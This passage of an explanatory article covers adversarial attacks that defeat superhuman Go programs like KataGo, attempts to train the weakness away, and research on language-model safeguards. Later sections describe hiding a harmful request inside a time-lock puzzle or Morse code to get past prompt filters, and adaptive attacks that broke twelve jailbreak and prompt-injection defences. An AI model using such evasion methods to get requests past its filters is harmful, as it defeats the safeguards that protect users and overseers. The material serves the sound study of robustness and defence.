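|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough. With 50 games, a measured win rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, since KataGo was examining more than 16,000 times as many positions as the attacker. The patch made little difference to this attack, which won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

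More search helped KataGo, but not enough. The team's expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had played the move that lost the game. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The expert also picked five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits. With a billion visits for each position, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

The attack depends on capturing a single ring-shaped group of stones. The attacker gives away most of the board to get KataGo to build the ring, so it has almost nothing left if the ring escapes. In sample games at ten million visits from FAR AI's *Cyclic attack*, the attacker won by between 90 and 168 points, on a board of 361, and lost by 128 and 283.

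Training this attacker took about 2,223 processor-days, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had, but towards the end of the curriculum each game took a lot of computing because KataGo was searching so deeply. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

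### A novice, two other programs and an expert

The novice who beat the attacker was Tony Wang, one of the researchers. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, Wang won two games against the encircling attacker, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and two against the passing attacker, by more than 250 points each. The games were not quite a fair test, because the attacker predicted Wang's moves by running KataGo's network. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped it win, since the attacker also did poorly against some of KataGo's earlier networks.

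The attacker had the same difficulty against other programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at settings where Wang and colleagues expected them to be superhuman. These rates are low, but a novice would normally win no games. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post explaining the research, a team member calculated that someone who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players in the world.

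Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, then tried the method. The Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. Pelrine studied records of the attacker's games and then played without computer help. The opponent was a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up on a public server, where it was the strongest program available. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

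Pelrine also won after giving the program a handicap of nine stones, which are extra moves that a weaker player receives at the start of a game. With that advantage, a top human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine later beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Others have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

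Leela Zero evidently had the same weakness as KataGo, but the trained attacker was bad at exploiting it in an unfamiliar opponent. The attacker had learned how KataGo replies, move by move, whereas Pelrine had learned the idea behind the attack and could adjust when Leela Zero played differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, also ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions containing rings, and reported under the same post that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did.

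Pelrine is a strong player, however. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares Pelrine's level to that of an international master in chess and warns readers that they probably could not beat KataGo the same way. A human attacker has to keep the ring trapped while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Pelrine's wins are good evidence that the flaw is broad enough for a person to learn and use, but the evidence that a bad Go player can beat KataGo comes from the attacking program.

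### Disputes about the result

When the team first published the passing trick, in late 2022, many Go players objected that KataGo had not really lost. Human players finish a game by agreeing which stones are doomed and removing them before counting. By that convention, KataGo had won easily. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level go AIs*, a LessWrong forum discussion, several people argued that the researchers had tested KataGo under rules it had not trained for.

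One of the researchers answered that KataGo had trained under many sets of rules, including these, and that its network receives the current rules as input. The team had also turned off the options that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. A commenter pointed out that KataGo's training rules did not require a player to capture doomed stones inside completely secure territory, but KataGo's territory in the sample games was not completely secure, so it would have lost under those rules too. With a little search, KataGo also stopped passing in these positions, which it would have had no reason to do if passing won the game. At least one of the critics withdrew the objection.

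A stronger complaint in the same discussion is that hardly anyone uses KataGo without search, and its network only has to suggest moves for the search to check. The network alone can be extremely fragile. Wang and colleagues found that a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random. The passing trick therefore reveals little about KataGo as people use it. Neither complaint applies to the encircling attack, because it works against deep search and wins by capturing stones, which counts under any rules.

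Some readers thought the amount of computing used to train the attacker made the result less impressive, and the objection has some force. An early version of KataGo needed only 513 processor-days of training to beat ELF OpenGo, which was already superhuman. The encircling attacker used more than four times that, so the researchers could have trained an excellent Go player with the same computing. But an excellent Go player would not have lost to a novice, and an early KataGo would have had little chance of winning 97% of its games against a much stronger later version. The attacker learned how to beat one opponent but gained almost no general skill at Go.

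Only the first attacker needs that much compute. Pelrine needed some game records and time to study them. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* likens him to a chess player who uses a computer to prepare for a match and then plays the moves unaided. Still, the amount of compute shows that the flaw was hard to find. People had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the flaw before.

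Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The programs already had well-known weaknesses. Many misread ladders, for example, a long chase across the board that is often the first tactic a beginner learns, and Wu had to add separate code to KataGo to handle them. The programs that lost to the encircling attack are also similar, since most closely follow the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. If the fault lies in the type of neural network they use, as Wu suspects, it might not extend far beyond Go.

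Other critics said the result was not news, because it was textbook knowledge that simple self-play produces players that a specialised opponent can exploit. The researchers replied that most of the machine-learning experts they had consulted beforehand expected the attack to fail. If simple self-play is the cause, other systems trained that way should have similar weaknesses, and the robots that fell over in front of a prone opponent are an example from outside Go. The team said in early 2023 that it did not yet know whether the type of network or the training method caused the weakness.

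## Why do capable systems keep such weak spots?

Training improves how a system handles a situation roughly in proportion to how often that situation comes up during training. A system can therefore become excellent at common situations while remaining bad at rare ones, and an attacker can make the rare ones happen.

### What the average hides

Suppose a system gets one ordinary input in 1,000 wrong and also fails on a special kind of input that makes up a billionth of its training data. Fixing the special failure would prevent one error per billion inputs, and so would reducing ordinary errors by one part in a million. Training that minimises average error therefore puts almost no pressure on the special failure. Testing is unlikely to reveal it either, since a developer who tries a million random inputs has about one chance in 1,000 of finding it.

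Most attackers get some feedback from the system, which can greatly reduce the number of tries they need. Suppose each input consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, which allows about 1.07 billion inputs, and exactly one of them makes the system fail. If nothing changes until all 30 choices are right, the attacker must try about half the inputs on average, or about 540 million. If the system's confidence drops a little with each right choice, the attacker can test the choices one at a time and needs at most 31 queries. Real attacks fall somewhere between these two cases.

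In self-play, a system's own habits determine which positions it rarely sees. Large, vulnerable rings of stones are rare enough that self-play did not train KataGo to handle them, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to find and remove the easy exploits and leave only hard ones. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimates that such rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

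Nearly every position in the middle of a Go game is new, and KataGo plays most of them superbly, so rarity alone can't explain its weakness with rings of stones. Something must have made it generalise badly to rings in particular.

### A rule that fails on rings

In comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that KataGo's network had learned a faulty way of counting liberties, the empty points next to a group. The network was convolutional, so in each layer, every point on the board received information only from the points around it. To count the liberties of a long group, it had to pass partial counts from stone to stone. For example, one point might receive a count of three from the east, add one for an empty point to the north, and pass a count of four to the west.

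This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree. In a ring, the counts can keep going round, adding the same liberties again. Over 40 layers, a count could travel twice round a ring of 20 stones. Code that explores a maze has a similar bug if it doesn't record which places it has already visited. Keeping that record takes extra memory, and Wu argues that a simpler rule would be right in more than 99.9% of games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn the correct one.

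One reader doubted this theory because KataGo can solve other problems involving liberties inside a surrounding group. Wu replied that this supported the theory, since KataGo failed specifically when the surrounding group formed a large ring. In many positions that KataGo misjudged, breaking the ring removed the error, even when the inner group was still surrounded. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few network layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Wu was more than 70% confident that the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data was the main reason for the flaw.

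Wang and colleagues looked for the fault inside the network. They made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with a complete ring in only one of them. In two of these pairs, the change did not affect the liberties, the safety of any group or the best next moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

The researchers then compared the network's activations in the two positions, layer by layer. Each layer computes 256 maps of the board, called channels. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when they compared the original network with a later one that had trained on ring positions. As a check, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and those channels showed nothing unusual.

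The study is good evidence that the ring itself triggers the error, though it covers only a handful of positions. It doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice. Wang and colleagues also warn that the channels in layer 26 "may not be the root cause", because the original and retrained networks already differ noticeably by about layer 21. They suggest targeting those channels directly. If changing the channels corrected KataGo's judgement, that would be much stronger evidence that they help cause the error.

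### Replacing the convolutional network

If the flaw came from passing counts between neighbouring points, a network that worked differently might not have it. A vision transformer, for example, lets every point on the board use information from every other point within a single layer. Wu had no firm expectation about whether one would avoid the flaw.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer in place of the convolutional network. It learned only from its own games, so it could not have picked up the flaw by imitating a convolutional program. After 563 processor-days of training, it was weaker than a convolutional program trained with the same amount of computation. Still, the researchers estimated that it played at the level of the best humans when it used 32,768 search visits per move.

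FAR AI's *Vision transformer* reports that the transformer also won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, the professional used a complicated opening pattern called the flying dagger, a known weakness of earlier Go programs. KataGo's developers had fixed this weakness by adding hand-built positions to its training, but the transformer had not trained on those positions. The transformer therefore shared a second known blind spot with earlier programs, even though its network was very different.

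The transformer also had the ring weakness. The original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After more training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, also beat the transformer by hand with a ring. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, where they have to be fairly small.

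The experiment shows that convolutional networks are not the only ones with this weakness. The rest of Wu's explanation could still be right, because a transformer trained on few large rings could also learn a shortcut that fails on them. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might avoid the problem. The retrained attacker could already build rings, so its success does not show that rings are the transformer's easiest weakness to find.

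The type of network may still affect how severe the weakness is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a small convolutional network with one of the same depth in which three of the ten blocks were transformers. They took 24 games in which the original attacker had got KataGo to build a ring, and had each network play on from the ring position against the attacker, 30 times per game. The convolutional network lost about 70% of the time and the mixed network 24%. The mixed network was also better at predicting who would own each point on the board at the end. But the attacker had trained only against KataGo, and one trained against the mixed network might do much better.

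KataGo has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. Attacking them would test whether a much stronger transformer still has trouble with rings.

### Is self-play to blame?

After ruling out the convolutional network, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works only in those games.

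But the networks that Ju and colleagues tested had learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from the ring positions. Some of those losses may reflect general weakness, since the networks were small, but the result suggests that the flaw can arise without self-play. Large, vulnerable rings are very rare in both human and self-play games, so scarce data looks like the best of the three explanations.

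Another possibility is that self-play makes a program forget, as when a rock-paper-scissors player cycles through the three hands. *GARIP* (2026) tests this by comparing plain self-play with training that keeps the player close to a moving reference, such as a running average of its past play. If cycling is the problem, the reference should help only in games where plain self-play cycles. In a board game where plain self-play does not cycle, it was the hardest to exploit, as predicted, and a newly trained attacker won only 25% of games against it.

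There is little sign that KataGo once understood the attacker's traps and then forgot them. An early version of KataGo did survive the traps of a partly trained attacker more often than the latest version did. The team's expert studied those games and concluded that the early version probably hadn't noticed the traps. When it was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones.

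If these weak spots come from training against a narrow range of opponents, a wider range should help. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a test of this in the fighting game Street Fighter. An agent trained in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all the agents trained by two-player methods, some of which use a population of opponents. But a trained attacker still learned to win more than half its games against every agent. More varied opponents seem to reduce the weakness without removing it.

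If scarce data explains the weakness, KataGo should also have blind spots unrelated to rings, in positions where something that almost never matters decides the game. Tseng and colleagues found one involving Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position, which rarely affects the best move. They trained a new attacker that learned to set up positions where KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not capture one back because the rule forbade it. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

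### Older theories from image recognition

Researchers were trying to explain why small changes fool image classifiers long before the Go attack. An invented example illustrates several of their theories. Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs. It can use the animal's shape, which gives the right answer 95% of the time and is hard to alter. It can also use 10,000 faint regularities in the texture of the fur. Each averages +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1, so a single one gives the right answer only about 51% of the time.

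If the classifier averages all 10,000 texture values, the noise in the average shrinks to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. A cat's expected average of +0.03 is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the classifier is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who lowers each of the cat's texture values by 0.06, a tiny change compared with the noise in each value, moves the expected average to −0.03, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

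One theory is that capable systems have weak spots because training rewards them for using anything that predicts the answer, including patterns that an attacker can easily change. If so, separately trained systems should rely on many of the same fragile patterns, and attacks should transfer between them. Attacks on image classifiers and spam filters often transfer, and so does the Go attack. A faulty liberty count would also fit the theory fairly well, since it would work very well in ordinary games but fail badly when someone builds a ring.

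Another theory, based on geometry, is that tiny changes to every dimension of an input can add up to a large effect when there are very many dimensions. In the example, changes of 0.06 in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the average by only 0.0006, a hundredth as much as the attacker's coordinated changes. This explains why image classifiers can cope with random noise but not with an equally faint pattern designed to fool them. It explains less about Go, where an attacker places one stone at a time and cannot slightly change every point on the board.

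There may also be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A classifier that used only the animal's shape would resist the attack, but its ordinary accuracy would fall from 99.9% to 95%. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that robustness can reduce accuracy in this way. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no such fundamental trade-off, because it is already a contest, so a program that handles rings correctly is a better player. There may still be a small trade-off in practice, because a correct way of counting liberties would probably take up more of the network.

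Robustness can also require more data, because a robust system needs enough examples of every kind of rare case, including those a system could skip if it only had to be right on average. Suppose rings appear in one game in 1,000 and come in 50 kinds, and a network needs 10,000 games to learn each kind. It would need 500 million ordinary games, or 500,000 if every game contained a ring. KataGo's training results partly support this theory. Its developers started a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from ring positions, and within two months Wu reported a dramatic change in how the network judged many of them. Some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others.

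### Limits on filtering

A developer who can't remove a weakness might try to block the inputs that trigger it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this cannot work for some language models. They studied filters that check each prompt and reject harmful ones before they reach the model. Such a filter has to use less computation than the model, because a developer with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it instead of the model.

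Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a way of encrypting a message quickly so that decrypting it takes a fixed amount of computing time. In a well-known version, solving the puzzle means squaring a number over and over, and cryptographers believe that nobody can speed this up by using more computers. The attack on the filter then works as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle.
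2. The attacker uses a simple language model to write an innocent-looking prompt. Such a model normally uses random numbers to choose each word, but the attacker uses the digits of the puzzle instead.
3. The filter sees ordinary text. The digits look random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle, and the filter does not have time to solve it.
4. The target model works out the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the request.

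The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that there are many possible innocent prompts. It also concerns a model built to decode such messages, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model may be contrived. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a weaker and more standard cryptographic assumption can replace time-lock puzzles, and the result also applies to much slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time.

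Checking the model's answers instead of its prompts does not solve the problem in general. Ball and colleagues prove, again assuming time-lock puzzles exist, that for some definitions of harm a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter uses more computation than the model. This result only matters when harm is hard to recognise, so a filter can still detect swear words, for example.

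Ball and colleagues prove that no filtering method is guaranteed to work for every model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, since a filter might still do well on a particular model. They reply that contrived weaknesses have a history of becoming real. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. An attacker also doesn't always need cryptography to exploit a gap between a model and its filter. If the model can read Morse code and the filter can't, a harmful request in Morse code may be enough.

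## Can the weakness be trained away?

If KataGo misjudges large rings mainly because its training included too few of them, the natural remedy is to add more. KataGo's developer tried this first, and Tseng and colleagues later tried it more thoroughly. Both defences held up well against the attacks KataGo had trained on but failed against attackers trained afterwards.

### Starting games from dangerous positions

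In December 2022, David Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the encircling attack. KataGo played both sides. A side that neglected a trapped ring lost the game, and the network learned from that result as it would from any other. Go players online kept finding new kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added those, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

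The defence took several hundred million training steps to have much effect, but eventually KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues report, however, that after KataGo had practised ring positions for five months, Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker against it. The retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% before the defence.

Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had had a full year of this practice. They first trained the same attacker further, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, a search that might take half a minute per move on a good home computer. The attacker now built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect the defence had stopped many other shapes from working, which would force an attacker to be more precise.

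The researchers also wanted to know whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings, so they retrained the original attacker from an early stage, before it had learned to build them. Partway through training, 59% of its games were reaching the 900-move limit, where the software picked a winner from the board as it stood. The researchers began to count such games as losses, then as worse than losses, and the stalling stopped. The attacker later discovered how to exploit the rule against repeating positions, a trick the researchers call the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, although 64 visits are enough to make this version of KataGo superhuman.

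The gift attack works much less well against deeper search. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's post about the research, Wu explained that the mistake is only two or three moves deep, which makes it easier for a search to find than a doomed ring. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, where the repetition rule doesn't matter and the gift is harmless. When Wu changed the rule setting in the dangerous positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

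In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the attacker from May 2023 and trained it against the patched network. The attacker learned to build a bigger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The extra training took 293 processor-days. The researchers stopped it while the attacker was still improving, because games against a deep search took a lot of compute.

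### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had been patching KataGo a few positions at a time while also trying to make it better at ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues wondered whether a program would run out of weaknesses if someone kept finding and fixing them with robustness as the main goal. They started with the undefended KataGo of June 2022 and the original encircling attacker, and repeated these steps nine times:

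1. Freeze the attacker and train KataGo to beat it. KataGo plays 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.
2. When KataGo's win rate stops rising, freeze KataGo.
3. Train the attacker against the frozen KataGo, which starts with very little search and gets more as the attacker improves.
4. Stop when the attacker wins most games at a chosen level of search, or when it has used up its budget.

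The first two steps went quickly. Each new version of KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on. Although the researchers had not planned it, each version also kept beating the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still contained games from every previous round.

The defended KataGo rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though its opponents were very weak players. With hardly any search, it remained easy to beat. The defence also seems to have made it weaker at ordinary Go, since the undefended version won 66% of games between the two at 4,096 visits each. Some of that weakness may be because the researchers simplified KataGo's usual training, for instance by leaving out handicap games.

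Every attacker in the nine rounds used a ring, but the details varied. The second built a very large group inside the ring. The fourth, fifth and sixth claimed territory first and let KataGo invade it, so that KataGo's stones closed around a small group at the edge. The seventh and eighth relied on kos, local fights in which the players take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth made a small diamond, which KataGo surrounded with a square.

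This last attacker trained against the final version of KataGo, which had no further training in response. It won 59% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512. It also beat all the earlier versions, including three that had looked hard to beat because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The researchers concluded that those attackers had probably just got stuck during training.

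An outside attacker would not have had nine rounds of practice against KataGo's intermediate versions. To imitate one, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker from the same early stage that had led to the gift attack, and let it play only against the final defended version. It found another ring attack rather than a new kind of weakness. The attacker leaves many of its own stones open to capture and gets KataGo to build a ring with a few gaps in it, at points where the connection is normally safe. Finally, it threatens to cut one of these connections. KataGo fills the gap, which uses up the ring's last liberty, and loses the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the attacker's loose stones.

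The fresh attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A second attacker, which started from the finished encircling attacker, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. This second attacker begins by passing several times, for no obvious reason.

### Why practice on one ring doesn't fix the others

A person who has learned to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all. Usually it is enough to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring dies, and that group has few liberties and no good defence. Based on this, Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never take over during a game and consistently do much better. None of the defended programs comes close to this standard, because an amateur could step in and save the game nearly every time.

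KataGo seems to learn about rings one kind at a time, and Wu pointed out under *Beyond the Board* that there are an enormous number of kinds. The ring may be large or small, solid or loosely connected. It may surround a big secure empty space of its own, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing to capture another group outside. Ten such features with two possibilities each would give 1,024 combinations, and nine rounds of training would cover very few of them.

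Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, and some are hard even for professionals after a lifetime of study. But self-play produces those fights constantly, so KataGo gets decent practice at them, and little of what it learns there carries over to rings. Wu advises against reading much into which ring an attacker ends up using. The attacker finds one or two flaws more or less by chance, and once those win games, its training does little to push it towards the rest.

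This fits the results better than the idea that KataGo cannot learn about rings at all. It learned to handle each ring it practised on, and learned the second batch faster than the first. But after well over a year of training, it still had not learned the general rule that a beginner picks up from a short explanation.

### What the attacks cost

The table gives the main results. The last column shows the ratio of the attacker's total training to its target's, counting the training of any earlier attacker it was developed from.

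| Target | Attacker | Target's visits | Won by the attacker | Attacker's training as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (undefended) | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
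| Final version after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Final version after nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |

For comparison, an identical copy of the target would win half its games against it and would count as 100% in the last column. These attackers won more than half of their games, or not much less than half, with a small fraction of the training.

These shares depend on the figure used for the defeated system's training, though. Tseng and colleagues put the training of the undefended KataGo at 21,681 processor-days, whereas Wang and colleagues had put it at at least 15,881. The same original attacker therefore counts as 10% of KataGo's training in the later paper and 14% in the earlier one. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had only 563 processor-days of training, so the attacker that beat it counts as 467%, mostly because the total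 includes training that Wang and colleagues had already done on the original attacker.

The fresh attacker took 1,401 processor-days, which can look like very little or quite a lot:

| Compared with | Processor-days | Fresh attacker's share |
|---|---|---|
| All the training behind the final KataGo | 28,296 | 5% |
| Everything added to make it robust, including the attackers it practised against | about 6,600 | 21% |
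| Only KataGo's own training in the nine rounds | 282 | about 500% |

The 5% figure compares the compute used to attack a system with the compute used to build it. Most of the 28,296 days went into making KataGo good at Go before anyone tried to defend it, so the figure is a poor measure of the defender's effort. The 21% figure compares attacker and defender more fairly, and the attacker still has the advantage, at least at 512 visits.

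The 282 processor-days cover only the work of defending against attacks that had already been found. One round of defence took between 8 and 85 processor-days, while one round of attack took between 238 and 1,195. Across the nine rounds, the attacks used 5,114 processor-days, about 18 times as much as the defences. Defending KataGo against a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, but a defender who wants to be ready for the next attack also has to find it, which takes far more.

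The ratio of 18 to 1 means that every new attack takes far more computing than the patch, which helps a defender who can tolerate losing a few times before patching the flaw. But a patch protects only against the attack that prompted it, and nobody knows how many more patches KataGo would need. The ratio also depends on when the researchers chose to stop each run. In the fourth round, for example, they used 420 processor-days on an opening stage of the attacker's training that they later decided they could have skipped.

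### Did the attacks get harder?

The original attacker still won 72% of its games against the undefended KataGo at ten million visits. No attacker has come close to that against a defended version. The best results were 56% and 42% at 65,536 visits, a search about 150 times smaller. The two attackers that started without knowledge of the nine rounds rarely won at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that their defences made attacks harder but not impossible.

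There is less evidence that attacks keep needing more computation as the defence continues. Retraining the ring attacker against the December 2023 network took 1,098 processor-days. The May 2024 network had trained more against rings, including rings from that attacker, yet beating it took only 293 processor-days, and the new attacker did better at deep search. The researchers suspect that the earlier attacker had a slow training schedule and happened to learn a narrow type of ring that was hard to improve. They don't think the later network was easier to exploit.

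Luck seems to matter a lot in this kind of training. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred processor-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The fresh attacker's progress had stalled when the researchers stopped, but nobody can tell from the curve whether it would have stayed stuck or improved just as suddenly. In another run, the researchers started the attacker from KataGo's own network, so it was already a superhuman player. It showed no improvement in 50 million training steps, by which time the other attackers were clearly learning. A failed attack on a defended program may therefore mean only that the attacker had a poor starting point.

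### Other ways to train a player

A different network architecture might learn more from the same data. A pure transformer still had the ring weakness, but the hybrid network that Ju and colleagues built lost far fewer games from ring positions than a convolutional network. The hybrid repeats a pattern of convolutional layers, which recognise local shapes, followed by a transformer layer, which relates distant parts of the board. It also read ladders more accurately (80% versus 59%).

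Unlike the nine rounds of adversarial training, this change also made the program stronger. The hybrid won 61% of its games against a set of older KataGo networks, and the convolutional network won 54%. The order of the layers mattered in tests on a small board, where a network that started with a transformer layer won only 44% of its games. A network made entirely of transformer layers won 40%. However, the attacker that the hybrid faced had never trained against it.

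Tseng and colleagues also suggest replacing ordinary self-play. One candidate is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a population of players instead of a single one. It finds the best mixture of the players it has, trains a new player to beat that mixture, adds it to the population and repeats. Suppose the population in rock-paper-scissors contains only rock. The best response is paper, so paper is added. The best mixture of rock and paper is all paper, so scissors is added next. The best mixture of all three is a third of each, which nothing can beat, so the process ends.

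PSRO trains against its own weaknesses by design, so it might find rings without help. But its central step, training a best response to a fixed opponent, is the same as training an attacker, which took the most compute in the nine rounds. PSRO has to do this twice in rock-paper-scissors but might have to do it thousands of times in Go, and each attempt might miss the flaw.

DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, avoids that step. It trains by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. Once its play stabilises, the new strategy becomes the reference and training continues. The penalty reduces cycling, and in theory the strategy approaches an equilibrium. Stratego's game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, so Go's size is no obstacle to using this method. But if scarce data is the main cause of the ring weakness, a Go program trained this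 way could still have it. Tseng and colleagues did not test either method.

Their other proposal is to find attacks with less computation, so that a defender can train on many more of them. In latent adversarial training, for example, the trainer disturbs the network's internal activations directly and trains it to perform well despite the disturbance, without having to find a real position that would cause it. This could ease the bottleneck, provided the artificial disturbances resemble those that real attacks produce.

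### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still training. According to its training site, volunteers have contributed more than 95 million games since the current run began in November 2020, and two strong new networks came out in March and April 2026. The program moved to transformers that summer. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page on the same site, mentions that work on blind spots was continuing through 2025. It also notes that Go networks in general are still weaker than usual in positions with very large groups or races to capture, both of which the encircling attack involves.

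In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. This was an ordinary handicap match, and it doesn't show that KataGo is still open to the old attack. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin received a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points, mostly by holding territory, without a major fight in the centre.

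Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2026 networks against a newly trained attacker. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues did not test a new, larger KataGo network because they would have had to adapt their attack software to run it. The 2026 networks may well handle rings better, since they have a different design and two more years of training. But the May 2024 network beat every attacker it had trained against, and its weakness showed only after someone trained a new attacker.

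## Do defences of language models survive an attacker who adapts?

Defences of image classifiers were failing against adaptive attackers long before KataGo's did, and most defences of language models have gone the same way.

### Broken defences of image classifiers

After researchers learned that tiny changes to a picture could fool a neural network, some built detectors to reject altered pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors, from seven recent papers, and evaded them all.

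Carlini and Wagner got past the detectors with an existing kind of attack. An attacker usually alters a picture step by step to raise a score that measures only how wrong the classifier is. Carlini and Wagner chose a different score for each detector, so that the search would find pictures that fooled both the classifier and that detector. An attacker could avoid the properties the detectors relied on, which researchers had thought all altered pictures must have.

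Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke more defences in 2018. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke others in 2020, arguing that only an attacker who knows a defence and adapts to it can test it properly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) cite both papers as part of a pattern in which leading conferences publish a defence and somebody soon breaks it with a variant of a simple, known attack. Since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about military ciphers in 1883, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows how the system works.

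One kind of adversarial training has done better at defending image classifiers. At every step of training, the developer searches for a new attack on the current version of the network and trains the network on it. According to Nasr and colleagues, only this method has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of change that the search covered. Training on a collection of attacks prepared in advance fails quickly. By 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues had built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can break image defences on their own.

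### Twelve defences of language models

Researchers who defended language models mostly did not apply these lessons. Many tested their defences on fixed lists of prompts that had worked against older models. Others ran a general-purpose search with a small budget and did not adapt it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than that in image research a decade earlier. In October 2025 they published attacks on twelve defences, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection.

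Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not overlook it. RPO adds wording that an automated search selected for preventing harmful answers.

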